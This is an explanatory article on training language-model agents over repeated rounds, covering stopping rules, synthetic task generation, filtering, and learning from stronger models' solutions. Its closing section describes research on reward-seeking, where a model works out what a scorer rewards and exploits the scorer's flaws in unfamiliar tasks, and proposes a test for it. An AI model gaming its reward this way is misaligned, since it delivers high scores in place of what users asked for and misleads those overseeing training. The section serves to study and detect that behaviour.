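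Suppose that the first four rounds truly improve the model by 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and that the fifth makes it worse. With 300 validation tasks and one attempt at each, a true gain of 2 points will look like a drop 22% of the time, and a true gain of 1 point 35% of the time. Because this mistake can happen in several rounds, a rule that stops at the first drop would end the loop before round four at least 37% of the time. With eight attempts per task, it would still do so at least 10% of the time.

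Stopping only after two rounds in a row without a new best score works much better. For the loop to end before round four, the third round would have to score below the first despite being 5 points better, or the second would have to score below the starting model despite being 7 points better. The chance of either error is at most about 3%, even with one attempt per task. The rule usually means running two extra rounds after the best one, but they do no harm if the loop saves every model and returns to the one with the best validation score.

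If two rounds score within about one standard error of each other, the earlier one is usually safer, because repetition, answer length and the loss of other skills often increase with further rounds. Developers can then retrain from the start on all 1,500 tasks, including the 300 held back for validation, for the chosen number of rounds. This takes nearly as much computation as the first run, and only the test set is left for checking whether the new model is as good.

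## Adding tasks and solutions from stronger models

Better pairs, losses and schedules all use the tasks a loop already has. A stronger model can supply solutions to tasks the learner never solves, and it can write new tasks. Both kinds of help have raised scores on tasks not used in training. However, none of the experiments described here compares scores round by round for the same loop with and without that help, so they don't show whether it would delay a decline in scores.

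### Two proposals from 2024

Song and colleagues, whose agents did best after one or two rounds, suggested that GPT-4 could construct more varied preference pairs as training went on. Xiong and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 could write more training tasks. More varied pairs would give the shopping agent another way to find the same hair growth treatment, but they wouldn't make the training set a larger sample of the tasks the agent will meet later. New tasks would, because they would add requests for different products.

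The first proposal also relies on GPT-4 being able to solve the tasks, and in Song and colleagues' tests it often couldn't. With one worked example in its prompt, GPT-4 succeeded on 42.9% of familiar kinds of ALFWorld task, while their 7-billion-parameter agent reached 68.6% after one round of DPO. On WebShop, GPT-4 scored 63.2 and the agent 67.4. Today's best models are far more capable than GPT-4, but it is still worth testing a general model on a sample of the tasks before paying for thousands of its solutions.

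Writing a task can be easier than solving one, provided that something other than the writer's own opinion establishes the right answer.

### Writing a task from its answer

*DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) creates tasks by running tools first and then writing a question that the results answer. The more obvious procedure is to ask a model for a task and then look for the answer, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out that the model may ask for something the available tools can't deliver. If another model simulates the tools, the answers may also be unreliable. The method shares only its name with the DIVE of Qin, Liu and Liu.

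DIVE starts with 373 working tools for web search, running code, finance, biology, medicine and academic research. For each task, it randomly draws 15 to 50 of these tools, a topic such as the cancer drug erlotinib, and three to five example questions. The examples come without solutions and only suggest what form a question might take. One example, about the percentage of a company's 2023 orders that went to California, suggests a question that involves looking up records and then calculating a share.

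Claude 4 Sonnet then calls the tools for up to six steps and writes a question and answer based on what they return. The question becomes the starting point for another search, and the third version of the question enters the training set. The tools have already returned the facts behind the answer, so at least one sequence of tool calls leads to it. Errors are still possible because the model could misread a result or a live website could change.

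The same procedure could produce tasks for a shopping agent. A program would pick a product, record its options and price, and have a model write a request that the product satisfies. WebShop's existing scorer could then check the agent's purchase.

### Removing duplicates and choosing useful tasks

Models often write the same task in slightly different words. He and colleagues convert each task into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and count two tasks as different only if the cosine distance between their embeddings exceeds 0.15. Five other rules barely changed their estimate of how much additional tasks help. For shopping requests, comparing the target products also makes sense, because two very different descriptions can lead to the same page.

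The new tasks need to be compared with the validation and test tasks in the same way. A stronger model may have seen a public test during its own training and may reproduce parts of it, even if the test isn't in its prompt. Keeping whole products or topics out of training is safer. DIVE's own test of familiar kinds of task used 800 tasks on topics that didn't appear in training.

The next step is to find tasks of the right difficulty for the learner. Before reinforcement learning, DIVE had the learner attempt each candidate task eight times and kept tasks with one to five successes. The table shows how often such a filter would keep tasks of different difficulty.

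| Learner's chance of success per attempt | Chance that the filter keeps the task |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 50% | 85% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 95% | under 1% |

The filter favours difficult tasks over easy ones, which makes sense because the learner will improve during training. It also removes many tasks with wrong answer keys, since the learner may never match the key. But if the learner answers such a task correctly 70% of the time and gives the key's wrong answer 10% of the time, the task looks hard and the filter keeps it 57% of the time. Training on it would then reward the wrong answer. Checking tasks where the learner's most common answer differs from the key would catch these cases.

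Filtering can take more computation than training. DIVE selected 3,200 tasks from 38,000 candidates, or about 8%. At that rate, finding 1,200 new tasks would require about 14,000 candidates and 114,000 trial attempts. A training round with eight attempts at each of 1,200 existing tasks takes 9,600 attempts. Candidates written to target the learner's current failures might pass the filter more often.

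### Mixing new tasks with the original ones

The original tasks show what users want, so new tasks should supplement them. He and colleagues estimate that training begins to collapse when synthetic tasks outnumber real ones by about 3.4 to 1. By that estimate, 1,200 original tasks could support about 4,100 synthetic ones. The estimated limit is 9.4 to 1 for environments and 1.4 to 1 for attempts. He and colleagues link this order to how closely each kind of data is tied to facts outside the model.

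These ratios depend on how the data are made. DIVE trained only on synthetic tasks and still improved on tests that other people wrote, perhaps because real tools supplied the answers. The ratio of 3.4 is therefore a better warning level than target. The validation and test sets should contain only original tasks, since a model can learn the task writer's habits without getting better at users' requests.

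### Variety compared with quantity

Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 48,000 successful trajectories from GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model with public weights, and then used GRPO on the 3,200 filtered tasks. Imitating the larger model raised the average score on nine outside tests by 16.2 points, nearly three-quarters of the 22.2-point gain from both stages together.

The table includes WebExplorer-8B, a model for searching and browsing the web that several of the same researchers had helped train from the same starting model.

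| Test | Before | After imitation | After GRPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general research) | 22.4% | 49.3% | 61.2% | 50.0% |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 2.0% | 28.0% | 34.0% | 4.0% |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 38.4% | 50.2% | 57.3% | 17.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 10.8% | 13.2% | 18.3% | 7.0% |

WebExplorer improved greatly on the research test, which suits its training, but did worse than the starting model on medical records and software bugs. Testing only on web research would not have revealed these losses.

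WebExplorer's training differed in many ways, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues also ran a closer comparison. Using the same teacher, they trained one model on 48,000 trajectories from tasks that used only search and browsing, and another on 48,000 trajectories from DIVE. The search-and-browsing model scored 22.5 on average, and the DIVE model scored 32.2.

A further experiment increased either the number of tasks or their variety. One series grew from 12,000 to 48,000 search-and-browse tasks. The other stayed at 12,000 tasks but spread them over one to four subject areas, each with its own tools. The varied set of 12,000 gave better results on the outside tests than the narrow set of 48,000. Adding narrow tasks mainly helped with the kind of task the model had practised. However, the outside tests cover many kinds of work, so they favour varied training.

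Chen, Zhang and colleagues started with finance tasks and expanded the training set to 48,000 tasks in two ways. Drawing different subsets of the same finance tools gave limited gains that soon levelled off. Scores kept improving for longer when they also added tools from other subjects.

For a WebShop agent that will only ever use that shop, the natural addition is more requests for different products. If the agent will also use other sites, adding a second shop with a different search page and checkout would probably help more.

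### Learning from a stronger model's solutions

Singh and colleagues found that a smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from a larger one's solutions to competition problems than from its own. The larger model had solved about 5,000 of the training questions. Training on just one of its solutions per question worked better than training on human-written solutions to a larger set of questions. Training on several per question also worked better than the smaller model's own rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, an advantage Singh and colleagues attribute mainly to the number of questions the larger model could solve. Its solutions therefore made more of the existing tasks usable for training.

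A stronger model can also correct the learner's attempts. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, called STeP. An agent is first trained to imitate half of the available expert trajectories. It then attempts the remaining tasks while Qwen1.5-110B-Chat checks every step. In one example, a buyer wants a beige bath brush and the agent selects green. The larger model explains the mistake and selects beige, and the agent completes the purchase.

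STeP keeps such trajectories if they end in success and don't contain too many errors. It then trains the original model on them and the first half of the expert trajectories. Wrong steps stay in the text but don't count towards the loss, so the model can learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it. The data mainly follow Song and colleagues' dataset.

| Training data for Llama 2 7B | WebShop | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar |
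|---|---|---|---|
| Half the expert trajectories | 55.5 | 66.7 | 54.1 |
| All the expert trajectories | 56.5 | 65.2 | 61.1 |
| Half, plus 708 corrected attempts | 61.8 | 71.9 | 66.0 |

The last model used about 3,500 trajectories instead of 5,600 and scored 5 to 7 points higher on each test. The corrections covered situations created by the agent's mistakes, which expert trajectories rarely contain. The larger model itself scored only 22.1 on the unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks when given one worked example, so a teacher may be able to recognise a bad step in a task it usually fails.

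STeP helped newer models much less. Compared with training on all the expert trajectories, it raised the average score across the three environments from 58.3 to 58.9 for Mistral 7B and from 65.7 to 67.0 for Llama 3 8B. Both models scored lower on ScienceWorld. STeP also collects its corrections only once, so it isn't a test of repeated rounds.

The stronger model's explanations matter as well as its actions. *AGENTBANK* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) assembled about 51,000 trajectories from 16 sets of agent tasks and used GPT models to explain each step. On familiar kinds of task, Llama 2 7B averaged 41.6 when trained with the explanations and 41.2 without them. On unfamiliar kinds, it averaged 29.5 with them and 22.8 without. Without explanations, the model had apparently adapted to the familiar tasks in ways that didn't carry over. Adding reasoning to old solutions might therefore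 reduce overfitting even when the set of tasks stays the same.

### Repeating a few demonstrations

When solutions are expensive, a training loop may have answer keys for thousands of tasks but full solutions for only a few. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026) studies this case with 128 mathematical demonstrations and about 46,000 problems that have only an answer. Its method, FEST, uses every demonstration in each of 600 training steps, far more than the 25 to 100 uses at which repeated problems began to do harm under GRPO.

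FEST treats each demonstration as the chosen half of a preference pair and the model's latest attempt as the rejected half. The DPO loss gives a pair less weight as the model's preference for the demonstration grows, so the demonstrations gradually lose influence. Meanwhile, the model continues training with GRPO on the other problems. In a second version, Yan and colleagues keep this shrinking weight but use GRPO's update for the model's own attempts. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

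| Training in addition to GRPO on the other problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8% |
| GRPO on the 128 demonstrated problems | 40.6% |
| Imitation of the 128 solutions, shrinking weight | 39.9% |
| Imitation and pushing down the model's own attempts, shrinking weight | 42.4% |
| Only pushing down its own attempts, shrinking weight | 28.8% |

Combining imitation with training that made the model's own attempts less likely helped. Imitation alone added almost nothing, and making the attempts less likely without a good example to follow made training collapse. A fixed weight gave 37.3%, but that experiment used the full set of demonstrations, so it doesn't isolate the effect of letting the weight shrink.

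Repeated GRPO training on the 128 demonstrated problems raised average accuracy slightly but lowered pass@8 from 59.7% to 54.8%. Yan and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. The second version of FEST raised pass@8 to 61.1%.

Both versions of FEST beat GRPO by 1.4 to 2.6 points with each of four sets of demonstrations. All eight comparisons use the same GRPO score, and three of the six tests have only 30 or 40 questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

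Beta needs adjusting when solutions are long. If training raises the probability of each token in an 8,000-token solution by about 5%, the solution's log-probability rises by about 400. With beta at 0.1, that alone adds 40 to the margin, and the pair stops affecting the weights. With beta at 0.01, the same increase adds 4. Yan and colleagues found that values from 0.001 to 0.1 worked best.

### Several solutions or several versions of one problem

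Training a model on a stronger model's solutions can also make a problem it could not solve suitable for reinforcement learning. In *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed a competition problem 4,096 times. After training on 50 solutions from the larger QwQ-32B, it succeeded in seven of 512 attempts. At that rate, only 10% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success, but a group of 512 would contain about seven. After 50 steps of GRPO with groups of 512, the model solved the problem 80% of the time.

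Chen, Gao and Wu tested whether the model had merely memorised the answer by writing a program that solves the problem for any parameters and using it to create eight variants. The model occasionally solved some variants before training on them, which suggests that it had learned part of the method. After 80 more training steps on the variants, its accuracy on them exceeded 80%, which shows learning on practised problems rather than new ones.

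A solver program gives reliable answers to puzzles, calculations and database queries with very little compute. But the variants of a task may all need the same method. Training on them makes the model less likely to memorise one answer, but teaches it little about other kinds of problem.

*CoScale-RL* also compares training on several solutions per problem with training on a wider range of problems. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on 30,000 solutions to 4,700 problems, while another trained on 32,000 problems with one solution each. On 200 new problems from the same collection, the first model scored 4.3% after imitation and 14.2% after reinforcement learning. The second scored 2.5% after imitation and 5.6% after reinforcement learning with GRPO.

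The result seems to favour more solutions over more problems, but the first model's reinforcement learning also used larger groups of attempts for hard problems and trained on groups of problems separately. In a smaller experiment, training on several solutions to each of 90 problems gave 11.5% accuracy on those problems, compared with 3.8% after training on one solution to each of 1,800. Chen, Gao and Wu acknowledge that the larger set of problems generalises more widely. Extra solutions seem most useful for getting a model started on problems it can't yet solve.

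### Tasks the model writes for itself

The model being trained can write its own tasks instead of relying on a stronger model. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model writes short programs and sets itself tasks such as predicting their output, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one copy of a model writes mathematics problems and another solves them. The solver's most common answer is treated as correct, and the writer earns the most reward when about half of the solver's answers match it.

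*R-Zero* replaces old problems with new ones, but as the problems got harder, the share of correct answer keys fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. Mathematics scores still rose, though three rounds may be too few to show a later decline like the one wrong labels caused in Fu and Xue's chatbot.

An interpreter prevents wrong answer keys of this kind, but the model may still write many versions of the tasks it already knows. Duplicate checks and tests on human-written tasks are as important here as when a stronger model writes the tasks. Taking topics from an outside source, such as product pages or code repositories, would make the tasks depend less on what the model tends to generate.

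### Costs and limits of stronger models

Keeping only a stronger model's successful solutions skews the training set towards easy tasks. *AGENTBANK* calls this difficulty bias and notes that an earlier dataset had discarded more than 90% of its trajectories because GPT models failed. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the stronger model solves 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. With one attempt per task, 80% of the successful solutions come from easy tasks. With up to four attempts per task and one success kept from each, that share falls to 63%.

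More attempts don't help with tasks the teacher never solves. For these, *AGENTBANK* gives the teacher, GPT-4, its failed trajectory and the correct answer, asks for a new trajectory, and checks it by carrying out the actions. This produces solutions to some hard tasks, but a solution may rely on a guess that only someone who knows the answer would make. In some simulated houses, a search program with full access to the environment finds the actions instead, and a model explains them.

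A correct solution can also differ too much from the learner's own work. In *CoScale-RL*, imitating one long solution per problem lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter model's score from 24.7% to 17.9% on 54 competition problems. Chen, Gao and Wu suggest that the solutions were much longer than the model could manage. STeP reduces this problem by letting the learner write most of each trajectory. Another precaution is to choose the shortest of several correct solutions.

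Training only on agent trajectories can damage other skills. When Song, Xiong and colleagues left general conversations out of the mixture, Llama 2 7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 47.7% to 23.1%. Conversations made up only 10% of the full mixture, but they prevented most of this damage.

Yan and colleagues list legality and the price of commercial models among the concerns about copying solutions from existing models. Some providers restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, so developers should check the terms for both tasks and solutions. Using a teacher model with public weights can avoid the fees, though its licence may have its own conditions. Human experts are also expensive. Yan and colleagues point out that it took about 1,000 people with graduate degrees to produce the 2,500 questions of a well-known exam for AI models.

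Developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to use as a teacher, but they can still use solver programs, real tools and independent checks. A student model can also outperform its teacher. After GRPO, the 8-billion-parameter DIVE model scored 67.3% on one set of financial research tasks, while the 120-billion-parameter model it had imitated scored 61.0%. The teacher still scored higher on most of the other outside tests.

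### A possible side effect of variety

More varied tasks may favour strategies that work in many environments, and some of these are undesirable. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to study when reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking, in which a language model reasons about what will earn a high score and acts accordingly. It suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the mathematical model, even a strategy that starts out very rare can come to dominate if the training is diverse enough.

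Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts in one shop. A trick that works only in that shop can earn reward in every attempt. If the attempts are instead spread evenly over 100 environments, the trick can earn reward in only 100 attempts, while working out what the scorer rewards can earn it in all 10,000. Useful general habits, such as checking a product's options before buying, have the same advantage.

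If the scorer rewards exactly what users want, the two kinds of strategy may produce the same behaviour. They differ when the scorer has a flaw, and a reward-seeking model may then look for the flaw in unfamiliar tasks too. A test for this would include tasks where the highest-scoring action is not what the user asked for, and an independent judge would assess the result.
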